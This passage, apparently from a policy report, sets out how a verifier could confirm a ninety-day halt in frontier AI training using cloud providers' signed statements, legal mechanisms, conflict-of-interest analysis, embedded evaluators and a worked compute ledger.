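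The table needs two columns, one with peak speed for the upper limit and one with measured training speed for what was practical. Measured speed increases as software improves. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that, in a November 2026 industry benchmark, Nvidia chips had become 20 to 85 percent faster, depending on the task, and AMD's had gained about 20 percent on the same hardware. A verifier using the previous round's measurements would have underestimated both. The largest entries Hardwareluxx lists include Nvidia, Google and AMD systems but none with Trainium chips, so the verifier would have to test those itself or use their peak speed.

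The verifier should finalize the conversion table before the halt and leave it unchanged until the halt ends. If it corrects a conversion during the halt, it should recalculate every total from the beginning. Otherwise, a change in the table could look like a change in what the developer was doing.

#### A single recipient

Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete for the same customers, and the shared record would show each of them how much capacity its rivals had rented to the developer and how heavily that capacity was used. Seferis and Fist allow for providers to share this information with one another, but when verifying a halt, it is better for each provider to send it only to the verifier. The verifier can then question one provider without disclosing another's figures. For example, if Amazon's and Google's traffic match suspiciously, it can ask Google to explain a transfer at a certain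 time without mentioning Amazon.

The verifier needs hourly figures from each provider, because a final total wouldn't show when the unexplained capacity occurred. The four groups of 500 H100s would be much more concerning if they were active during the same hours and exchanging data than if they were active at different times. If one provider sends nothing, the verifier counts all the capacity the developer rents there as unexplained, which could put the sum over the limit.

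## What each provider signs, on what legal basis, and who checks it

A verifier can rely much more on a provider's hourly figures when a named person is accountable for them. Without a signature, a spreadsheet from Oracle or CoreWeave is only a customer report, and nobody has promised that it is complete. The provider should therefore sign a statement when the halt starts, every thirty days during it, and when it ends.

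### The provider statement

Microsoft could not honestly sign a single sentence confirming that OpenAI has stopped training, though the parties may want one for simplicity. Microsoft knows which machines OpenAI held and whether they were on, but for most of them it knows what they were doing only from what OpenAI told it. The draft below separates what Microsoft knows directly from what OpenAI told it.

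| Item | Draft wording | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Entities | This statement covers our company and every company we control. It covers all capacity we supplied to the companies on the verifier's list, directly or through a reseller. | The provider's contracts; for a reseller's customers, only what the reseller says |
| 2. Capacity | At [site], we supplied [number] chips of [type], owned by [owner], from [hour, date] to [hour, date]. | The provider's records |
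| 3. State | The attached table gives, for each hour, how many of these chips were returned, off, disconnected, idle or in use. | The provider's records and meters, where it has them |
| 4. Use | The developer has told us that the chips in use were serving [models]. We have checked this only by [method]. | The developer |
| 5. Method and error | We counted chips from [record] and measured power with [meter], which is accurate to within [percentage]. We have no readings for [hours]. | The provider's records |
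| 6. Limits | At [site], we do not run the [scheduler, network, servers]. We cannot read the developer's code, data or weights. | The provider's knowledge of its own systems |
| 7. Changes | We will report any restart within one hour, new capacity at least a day before we hand it over, and any error within a day of finding it. | A promise by the provider |
| 8. Records | We stopped automatic deletion on [date] and will keep the full log for one year after the halt. | A promise by the provider |
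| 9. Signatory | I am responsible for [operations]. My staff searched all our records for these companies. I understand the penalties for a false statement. | The person who signs |

Providers and developers are most likely to blur item 4. A phrase such as "the cluster was used for inference" sounds like an observation even when it comes from a form the developer filled in. A provider that has run a workload classifier should give the result and error rate under item 5 and leave the interpretation to the verifier. A landlord that supplies only a building and electricity would leave many items blank, and the verifier could see from the blanks which records to get from somebody else.

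A large enough error in item 5 can make the statement useless. A meter accurate to within 1 percent at a 100 MW site leaves about 1 MW uncertain, enough to run roughly 700 H100s. A meter accurate only to within 3 percent leaves enough for about 2,100, more than the 1,600 that could use up the whole training allowance in the model terms.

Item 7 sets a one-hour deadline because large clusters compute so quickly. If the provider had until the next working day to report a restart, a developer that restarted 100,000 H100s on Friday evening could exceed the allowance by Sunday morning. Reporting new capacity is less urgent because the provider knows about it in advance.

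The executive who runs the data centers should sign, and the finance chief should sign for the billing figures. The sales executive who manages the developer's account shouldn't sign, because their pay may depend on keeping the customer. US law has required similar personal signatures since 2002. The chief executive and finance chief of every listed company must certify its financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one.

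### How auditors confirm bank balances

Auditors have long used this kind of document. To check a company's cash, an auditor writes to the company's bank, with the company's permission, and the bank replies directly to the auditor. In a stricter version, the auditor leaves the balance blank for the bank to fill in, so a careless bank clerk can't just agree with the company's number.

Most of the known failures of bank confirmations came from a false reply rather than a mistake by the bank. Peregrine Financial, a US futures broker that collapsed in 2012, had about $215 million less than it claimed. Its founder had told the auditors that a post office box he controlled was the bank's address, and he forged the replies. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after two Philippine banks disowned documents that supposedly showed €1.9 billion in accounts there. Whoever verifies a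 training halt should therefore find the responsible person at each provider without the developer's help and confirm the signature through a second contact at the same provider.

On the standard US bank form, the auditor tells the bank that it need not search its records in detail for other accounts. This is another weakness that a provider statement should not copy. It is tolerable when the auditor mainly wants to check a known balance, but the verifier also wants to find accounts that the developer left off its list. In item 9, the provider therefore states that its staff carried out a search.

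A bank is also better placed than a provider to confirm what it signs, because it owes the balance and so knows the amount. A provider similarly knows the number of chips and hours because it bills for them, but it has no comparable knowledge of what the customer did with them. A signed statement can therefore make items 2 and 3, but not item 4, about as reliable as a bank confirmation.

### Consent, contract and compulsion

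The quickest way to obtain the records is for the developer to consent, which could take only days. The developer writes to each provider, releasing the provider from its duty of confidentiality and naming the verifier, the records and the period they cover. The developer should not be able to withdraw its consent until the provider has handed over the final records, because otherwise it could secretly restart training and withdraw consent at once.

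The developer's consent permits a provider to answer but doesn't oblige it to, and the provider may have secrets of its own, such as prices and network designs. A developer also won't send a letter of consent to a provider it is secretly using.

A contract can close the first gap if the developer and the provider agree in advance on what happens in a halt. The contract would require the provider to stop deleting logs when it receives notice, to answer the verifier by a deadline, and to put the same duties on any company it rents from. It should also say who pays for the work. The verifier needs its own right to enforce these terms, because otherwise the two companies could agree to drop them when they are needed.

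Cloud companies already accept something like this for banks. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to secure rights of access, inspection and audit for themselves and their regulators in contracts for critical computing services. The main obstacle for AI is timing, because Anthropic's largest contracts run into the 2030s. The parties would have to amend them, but could do so when they next negotiate an expansion.

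Only legal compulsion works on a provider that refuses or that the developer never declared. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used it to order Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to supply information about their partnerships within 45 days. That is half of a ninety-day halt, and an extension or court challenge would add to the delay.

Other investigations could produce records too. The FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general calls a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Investigators and litigants can demand documents from third parties such as cloud companies, but only documents relevant to their own case. A US order may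 also not reach a foreign provider such as the British company Nscale.

A verifier should plan to use all of these methods. Consent gets the first records within days, a contract maintains the supply if relations worsen, and an agency with subpoena power can pursue companies that don't reply.

### Privacy and constitutional limits

Requiring cloud providers by law to report on AI training raises constitutional questions in the United States that consent mostly avoids. In *Compute Monitoring* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, 2025), Lu examines these questions. No court has yet ruled on such a law, so Lu argues largely from cases about phones, email and child abuse images.

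According to the article, Amazon promises not to disclose customers' content unless the law or a binding government order requires it. Microsoft says it answers only valid legal demands and builds no backdoors into its products. Google's terms are less explicit about its own access to customer data. All three sell confidential computing and let customers encrypt their data and keep the keys. So for some customers, a provider couldn't read the content of a training job without building a new tool.

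These are standard terms, but OpenAI and Anthropic negotiate their own, which may also make the number of chips confidential. The verifier should ask for a release that explicitly covers usage records.

#### When a provider becomes a government agent

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, but not by private companies. If Facebook searches its own platform for illegal images and reports what it finds, the government can generally use the report. But if the company searches mainly to help the government, courts may treat it as a government agent, and the Amendment then applies.

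The Supreme Court has set no clear test for when a company conducting a search is acting as a government agent, so federal appeals courts use different ones. Some ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company intended to assist the government. Others ask whether the government compelled the search, cooperated in it, or handed a public function to the company. Companies have often easily avoided being classed as government agents. Lu cites a 2021 case in which Facebook did so merely by asserting "an independent business purpose."

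The most important legal distinction for a halt is between requiring providers to report what they know and requiring them to search. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned files, because federal law required it to report illegal images it knew about but not to look for them. Lu concludes from this reasoning that a duty to report known training runs would probably be legally safe. A duty to monitor customers' training would be riskier, since providers don't appear to do this for their own purposes.

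A provider that hands over its billing records and power logs is sharing data it already collects. If the government ordered the provider to install current sensors and run a training classifier on the servers OpenAI rents, that would be hard to describe as part of the provider's own business. The check might still be lawful with a warrant or if a court found it reasonable. It is simpler to get the developer's consent for new sensors and to compel only existing records.

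If software flags a file and no company employee looks at it, courts disagree about whether the government may open it without a warrant. Two appeals courts have said that opening the file goes beyond the company's search, and two have said that it does not. A government-backed verifier should therefore be cautious about opening a developer's data just because a classifier flagged a cluster.

#### The third-party doctrine

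Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the numbers a person dials, which the phone company records for its own business, but not to what the caller says. Lu expects courts to treat computing much the same way. The amount of computing a customer bought, its usage logs and the machines assigned to it would probably be unprotected, while encrypted data and models would remain protected.

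This covers the first three items of the statement well. I am less confident that it covers the most detailed records, which exist so that someone can infer what a customer is doing. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to long-term records of a phone's location, partly because they reveal so much. The same year, a federal appeals court held that a city's collection of household electricity readings at fifteen-minute intervals was a search, although a reasonable one. A data center may get less protection than a home, but readings taken twice a second from a single row of servers reveal far more than a monthly bill.

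Courts also disagree about whether a customer consents to a search by accepting a provider's terms of service. Some have held that the terms remove any expectation of privacy, while others have held that terms granting a general right of access do not. One court found consent only where the terms made clear that the company would actively assist law enforcement. A contract negotiated by both companies' lawyers that names the verifier and lists the records should be much stronger evidence of consent than terms a user clicked through.

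#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment also limits what the government can force a company to say. Courts are lenient about required disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome, so Lu expects them to uphold a duty to report the time and size of a training run. They would probably be stricter about a duty to judge whether a model could be used maliciously. An order to write software that breaks the provider's own encryption would probably be unconstitutional, although courts never settled that question when the FBI demanded similar help from Apple in 2016.

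Lu recommends limiting reports to objective measurements, and admits that regulators would then learn less. For a halt, that loss is fairly small, because most of the checks on training clusters use only machine counts, power and traffic. Lu's argument is another reason to keep conclusions out of the statement. A provider can be required to report a fact such as "these 4,000 chips drew 6 MW", whereas "the developer did no frontier training" is a judgment.

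The Stored Communications Act of 1986 may be a bigger obstacle than the Constitution. It generally bars companies that sell storage or processing to the public from voluntarily giving customer records to the government. They can disclose the records if the customer consents or the government makes a proper legal demand. The Act does not stop them from giving private parties records other than content, so an accounting firm could receive voluntary answers that a regulator could not, unless the developer's contract forbids it.

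### What current law allows

None of the main AI laws gives a verifier a direct right to a cloud provider's records about a developer. The EU AI Act can be misread on this point because it uses "provider" to mean the company that develops a model.

| Law or agreement | Whom it covers | What it offers a verifier | Does it reach cloud providers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU | Demands for documents and information; access to models for evaluation | Only for models they develop themselves |
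| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of frontier models | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, protection for some employees who report dangers | Only as developers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Safety frameworks, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | Only as developers |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Companies that signed | A voluntary promise of internal controls and outside auditors | Google and SpaceXAI signed, but as developers |

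The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for withholding information or supplying false information. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same limit as in the model terms. But the Commission can ask only for what it needs to assess compliance or investigate systemic risks. The Act lets it take a model off the market but does not expressly let it stop a developer from training one.

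California's law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no materially false statements about its compliance. If the developer wrote the halt into that framework, the state could penalize it for falsely claiming to have stopped. The state still couldn't use the law to question Oracle or CoreWeave. SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers capable of training the biggest models and to be able to shut down the machines those customers used. Illinois' law appears to put its duties on developers, as California's does.

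The White House Accord imposes no legal duties. NDTV Profit listed the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (under its earlier name, xAI). Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave were not among them. In practice, the Accord has so far affected how developers deal with outside evaluators. ITPro reports that OpenAI cited it when announcing its first embedded assessments.

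### Providers' interests

A provider also has its own reasons to want the halt to look successful or to fail. The table combines the contracts described earlier with shareholdings disclosed by the companies or in court documents. Later funding rounds will have changed the percentages, so a verifier should require each provider to declare its current holdings with the statement.

| Provider and developer | Financial interest | Likely effect on the provider |
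|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About 27 percent of OpenAI after its October 2025 restructuring; $250 billion in cloud purchases | Favors a clean report and a short halt, but Microsoft also develops rival models |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion invested by the end of 2024; at least $110 billion in purchases | Favors a clean report and a short halt |
| Google and Anthropic | About 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025; at least $114.5 billion in purchases | Same as Amazon as an investor, but Gemini gains if Claude falls behind |
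| Oracle and OpenAI | $300 billion contract | Favors whatever keeps OpenAI able to pay |
| CoreWeave and OpenAI | $22.4 billion contract; OpenAI agreed in 2025 to take $350 million of CoreWeave stock | Same as Oracle, with the developer also a shareholder |
| SpaceXAI and Anthropic | Contract worth up to $120.5 billion, which either side can later cancel on 90 days' notice | Wants the rent, but competes with Claude and could use a suspicion as leverage |

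A provider that owns shares in the developer loses money if the public learns that the developer broke its promise, so it has a reason not to look too closely. A provider that depends on the developer's rent has the same reason, and it would rather see the machines doing permitted work than have the developer return them. Minimum payments weaken the rent motive, because the provider collects them even if the machines are off, and it may save on electricity.

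Competition has the opposite effect, because a provider that trains its own models gains from every extra week of a rival's halt and so may present an innocent transfer as suspicious. It could also use the halt to learn how the rival runs its clusters, which is another reason to send records only to the verifier.

The verifier can consider these motives when it weighs a provider's statement. If Microsoft reports unexplained activity at OpenAI, it is acting against its interests as an investor and supplier, so the report deserves a quick response. A statement from Microsoft that there was no such activity needs more checking. Both kinds of statement need checking when they come from SpaceXAI about Anthropic, because SpaceXAI has a motive to make either one.

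### Checking the provider

The verifier can start with the utility's electricity records, because the utility has no obvious reason to care whether a developer is training. Suppose they show that a site drew 100 MW. The verifier's meters show 72 MW for the server rows, and the provider attributes 23 MW to cooling and other equipment. The remaining 5 MW is enough for about 3,400 H100s, so the provider has to explain it. The verifier should also inspect the wiring for feeds that bypass its meters.

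Utility records are incomplete when a site generates its own power, so the verifier also needs generator readings and perhaps fuel bills. A large battery can hide hourly changes in power use, but it can't supply a hidden cluster for ninety days without recharging.

Next, the verifier can compare the statement with the raw logs behind it. It picks servers and days at random and watches an operator retrieve the original records, so that nobody has time to edit them. If 1 percent of the entries in the statement are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The verifier should spread the sample across sites and weeks, since false entries are likely to come from one cluster.

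Sampling the logs won't help if the provider falsified them when it wrote them. But someone would have to arrange the falsification, and technicians would probably notice that a building described as empty was hot and loud. Technicians need a way to contact the verifier directly, and the provider has to promise in writing not to punish them for using it. California's whistleblower protections cover employees of frontier developers, so the contract would need to give technicians at cloud companies equivalent protections.

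Employees who have read about a recent dispute at OpenAI may hesitate to call a verifier unless the terms of the halt explicitly allow it. OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, but the case could make employees cautious whichever side is right.

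Penalties for a false statement depend on who receives it. Knowingly lying to a US federal agency about a material fact in a matter within its jurisdiction is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A false statement to a private auditor may lead only to a lawsuit. The contract should therefore set its own penalty, in proportion to the capacity concealed. A provider would hardly notice a penalty the size of California's maximum fine for developers, which is $1 million per violation, or about five hours' rent for 100,000 H100s.

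### What became of the embedded evaluators

An evaluator inside the developer can see what the provider can't, including the job scheduler and the employees who use it. On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators this kind of access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. In the roughly three months since, both companies have admitted outsiders, but on quite different terms.

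The first dispute was over publication. The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters report, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish "without editorial control". Three days later, Anthropic had become more flexible, according to one person familiar with the talks. Anthropic said that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

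#### Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR may criticize these in public without revealing the redacted content.

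Other evaluators have less freedom. At the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, they carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at this level. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they evaluate. The same rule would make sense for whoever verifies a halt in training, and it should also cover business with the cloud providers.

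The best evidence of what an outsider can learn comes from an earlier METR project. From mid-August to late October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR also learned roughly when three unreleased models had finished training: one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. A verifier needs this kind of information, and no cloud provider could supply it from billing records.

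KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration at the time. That is a good reason to check a developer's own account from the inside. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the project was separate from the embedded evaluators, though he thought it showed why they were a good idea.

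The public could check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep other developers from learning how to speed up their AI R&D. A report on a halt could give away less to competitors, because its main finding would be whether training above a stated size took place between two dates. But Anthropic classes compute and training information as commercially sensitive, so the figures behind that finding would probably stay private.

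METR's access would still need some changes before it could be used to verify a halt. Evaluators can't see customer data or model architecture, so they couldn't re-run customers' requests, but they could compare the scheduler's log with the provider's chip-hours. If a provider reports that 20,000 chips were busy and the log lists jobs for only 15,000, someone would have to explain what the other 5,000 were doing.

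#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced its program on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, with access to the run's checkpoints and monitoring records. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. None of the four is assigned to check OpenAI's total computing or confirm that a training run has stopped.

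Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). This is the longest placement whose length has been published. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to a six-week placement starting in early December. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

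Critics have focused on the assessors' contact with staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

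Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's September promise, though it may satisfy the White House Accord. On the published terms, he is right. The shortfall would matter more in a halt, because two of the restrictions would apply to the evidence a verifier needs.

Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A secret training run would almost certainly produce such a model, so an evaluator under the same terms could find a violation but not be allowed to report it publicly. Transluce's complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that committee is part of the organization being examined.

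Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a cluster had started training again and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined. With signed statements from the providers, an evaluator could check the engineer's account against the hour when the cluster's power use rose.

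Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. This approach suits a halt well because the halt's terms already contain such claims. The agreement would have to give the evaluator the scheduler's logs, the list of cloud contracts and the payment records, and let the evaluator speak to any employee without notifying the developer. It would also have to let the evaluator tell the verifier about a violation immediately, regardless of any rules on publication.

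## A worked example: a ninety-day halt across five providers

Suppose a developer rents 1.8 million H100-equivalents from five providers, labeled A to E, and agrees to a ninety-day halt under the model terms. It gives up the small training cluster those terms permit, so none of its machines should be training. Half of the capacity is returned to the providers or switched off, and the other half keeps serving users. The developer is invented, but it has about as much computing capacity as OpenAI, for which Epoch AI's median estimate at the end of 2025 was 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

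Most of the earlier calculations assumed 8-bit training. This one uses 16-bit speed first and 8-bit speed later. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 40 percent utilization, an H100-equivalent performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in ninety days. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by its 8-bit speed, so this figure assumes that every other chip also loses about half its speed at 16 bits, as the H100 does.

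### Before the halt

Starting thirty days before the halt, the verifier obtains the developer's consent, has the providers preserve their records and builds the inventory of machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centers contain many specialized parts besides AI chips, so the suppliers of those parts may also know of an undeclared site.

This is also the time to record how much power the chips draw when they only serve a model. Scher and Thiergart propose that an inspector measure the power draw while reviewing the code that runs on the chips. Once the inspector has confirmed that the code only serves a model, the verifier can compare later power readings with this baseline without seeing the code again. The verifier needs a separate baseline for each model and type of chip, and a new one whenever the developer changes its serving software.

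By the day before the halt, the providers' counts should add up to 1.8 million, and the verifier should hold hashes of every model that will stay in service.

### Day 1

At the agreed hour, the developer stops its training jobs, saves the checkpoints and gives the verifier their hashes. The providers take back 300,000 H100-equivalents and rent them to customers who are entitled to more than ninety days' notice. They switch off another 600,000. If the chips switched off were all H100s at full load, power use would fall by about 870 MW. A drop that large should show on the utilities' meters as well as the providers'.

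Inspectors should first visit the buildings where the machines are switched off, because the developer still rents those machines and could use them again within hours. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with 1 million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once.

### The first week

The serving machines take longer to check because the verifier has to collect request logs, test the speed of the racks and match tokens to bills. Suppose it can account for only 90 percent of the serving half during the first week. The remaining 10 percent, or 90,000 H100-equivalents, could perform about 2.2 × 10^25 operations in seven days, slightly more than the estimated 2 × 10^25 used to train GPT-4. The verifier can account for those hours later only if the meters and logs were recording at the time, so both have to be working before day 1.

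The verifier should also ask whether the declared uses make sense. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. At $1.95 per chip-hour, $1 billion would rent about 237,000 H100s for the whole ninety days.

By the end of the week, the verifier has explained 98 percent of the serving half by matching it to users' tokens or by showing that the chips were idle. The last two columns show the unexplained remainder and what the developer could do with it during the halt.

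| Provider | Total | Returned | Switched off | Serving | Unexplained (2% of serving) | Possible operations in ninety days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 8,000 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| B | 500,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 | 4,000 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| C | 300,000 | 0 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 3,000 | 9.2 × 10^24 |
| D | 200,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 6.2 × 10^24 |
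| E | 100,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| All | 1,800,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 900,000 | 18,000 | 5.5 × 10^25 |

The ledger lists returned and switched-off machines as fully explained. This is reasonable only while the meters in the switched-off buildings read close to zero and the new customers keep paying for the returned machines.

An error of 2 percent would be a very good result, since no one has yet demonstrated even 5 percent. An error of 5 percent would leave a remainder of 45,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

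### What could escape

The 18,000 unexplained H100-equivalents could have performed 5.5 × 10^25 operations during the halt, nearly three times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. None of C, D and E had enough unexplained chips to complete a training run of 10^25 operations alone, but together they had enough for nearly two.

At 8-bit speed, with everything else unchanged, the total doubles to 1.1 × 10^26. The verifier could rule out a run of 10^26 using the 16-bit figure but not the 8-bit one. Because chip-hours don't show which number format a hidden run used, the verifier should rely on the 8-bit figure. The strict upper limit is 2.8 × 10^26, which assumes every chip runs at its full 8-bit speed for ninety days.

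#### What this means for the scope of the halt

The same 18,000 H100-equivalents would complete a training job of 10^24 operations in about 39 hours, or 20 hours at 8-bit speed. To rule out such a job over ninety days, the verifier would have to reduce the remainder to about 160 H100-equivalents out of the 900,000 that are serving. Accounting alone therefore can't confirm compliance with a ban on small runs.

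The parties could limit the ban to runs that accounting can rule out, but that would leave the developer free to do a great deal of fine-tuning and research. They could also keep the full ban and add other checks on the serving machines, such as re-running answers and limiting bandwidth. A simpler improvement is to switch more machines off. If the developer can serve its users with 810,000 H100-equivalents instead of 900,000, a 2 percent error leaves 16,200 unaccounted for, which at 8-bit speed could perform just under 10^26 operations in ninety days.

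#### If the verifier never finds Provider E

Suppose the developer leaves E off its list and E doesn't answer the verifier. The developer could then train on all 100,000 of E's H100-equivalents. They would pass 10^26 operations in about 29 days and could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 by the end of the halt, more than five times what could go undetected within the 2 percent error at all five providers.

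The ledger would even look slightly better, because the unexplained remainder would fall from 18,000 to 17,000. A verifier with limited time should therefore finish the inventory before trying to reduce the error on the serving machines from 2 percent to 1 percent.

### How often providers must report

Providers have to report often enough for the verifier to notice a run and have it stopped before it reaches a given size. The table shows how long a run would take to reach that size at 16-bit speed. At 8-bit speed, it would take half as long.

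| Machines used for training | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 600,000 switched-off H100-equivalents | 70 minutes | 12 hours | 4.9 days |
| 100,000 at an unlisted provider | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 18,000 among the serving machines | 39 hours | 16 days | 163 days |

The one-hour deadline in the provider statement is about right for the switched-off machines. At 8-bit speed, all 600,000 would need just under six hours to reach 10^25, so a report within an hour leaves almost five hours to switch them off again. An hour is too long to prevent a run of 10^24, which would take 35 minutes, so the power meters also need an automatic alarm.

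Two reports a week, no more than four days apart, are enough for the serving machines. A new group of 18,000 unexplained H100-equivalents would need about eight days to reach 10^25 operations at 8-bit speed, so the verifier would have at least four days to investigate. No reporting schedule would help with an unlisted provider, because that provider sends no reports.

On each of these twice-weekly dates, the verifier updates the ledger, asks about any change, and randomly picks new servers and answers to check. On days 30, 60 and 90, it also collects the providers' signed statements and compares them with the hourly records.

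More frequent reports don't reduce the 2 percent error. If the error comes from a slightly inaccurate speed test, it will be in the same direction every day, so it will add up. At 16-bit speed, the unexplained machines could have performed 1.8 × 10^25 operations by day 30, 3.7 × 10^25 by day 60 and 5.5 × 10^25 by day 90.

A short pause is therefore easier to confirm than a long one. With the ledger above, about 8.6 × 10^24 operations could go undetected during a two-week pause like OpenAI's in August, less than a sixth of the ninety-day figure. But after a two-week pause, a developer can resume the same run on day 15.

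### Day 31: serving load rises but billed tokens do not

Unlike the standing 2 percent, a discrepancy means that something has changed, and the change should have a cause. Seferis and Fist prefer some unnecessary inspections to a missed training run, and argue that the extra inspections are acceptable because so few companies can afford frontier training. The same reasoning applies here, since the verifier has only one developer to question.

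On day 31, the work done by Provider A's serving machines rises by 10 percent, from the equivalent of 250,000 busy H100s to 275,000, but the number of billed tokens stays the same. The verifier finds the change in the day 33 report.

| Innocent explanation | Next record to request | What it should show |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has added safety monitoring | The monitor's start time and the number of tokens it processes | The load rose when the monitor started, by about the expected amount |
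| Provider A's own customers are using the developer's models more | Provider A's invoices for the models it hosts | The missing tokens are on those invoices |
| Free users or staff are sending more requests | Request logs for each type of account | More unbilled requests, with staff use still under its cap |
| Each request takes more work | Lengths of prompts and answers, the share of text reused from storage, and a new speed test | The same number of tokens now needs about 10 percent more chip-hours |

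The monitoring explanation is quite plausible. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system adds an estimated 20 percent to the inference compute it covers. If the developer in this example began monitoring half of its work at Provider A, the load would rise by 10 percent with no increase in billed tokens.

The developer's own accounts may not reflect the use of models that a provider hosts. According to Epoch AI, since April 2026 OpenAI has received no share of the revenue when Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers. A verifier that looked only at OpenAI's income would miss the tokens that Microsoft serves to those customers.

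If none of these records explains the rise, the verifier should ask for the developer's register of research jobs and compare it with the hours when the load rose. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks all research jobs that run a model, so OpenAI could supply such a register. However, *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that customer requests run on separate infrastructure.

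The verifier should also check its own power meters for the rows where the load rose. The detector that Kimpson and colleagues tested has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent for each five-minute period, so it would raise about three false alarms a day on a meter whose machines were only serving models. A single alarm is therefore weak evidence. An alarm based on a full day of readings is much stronger evidence, because they could set the false-alarm rate for that period at 0.1 percent. The detector would probably miss machines that only generate RL attempts, so the verifier should also look for repeated large transfers into those machines.

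The verifier can't wait indefinitely for an explanation, because 25,000 H100-equivalents running at 8-bit precision would complete 10^25 operations in just under six days. If the developer has not explained the rise by the end of day 36, the verifier should tell the parties that it can no longer confirm the halt. It can restore its confirmation later if the records turn up and match.

### Day 52: a large transfer between two providers

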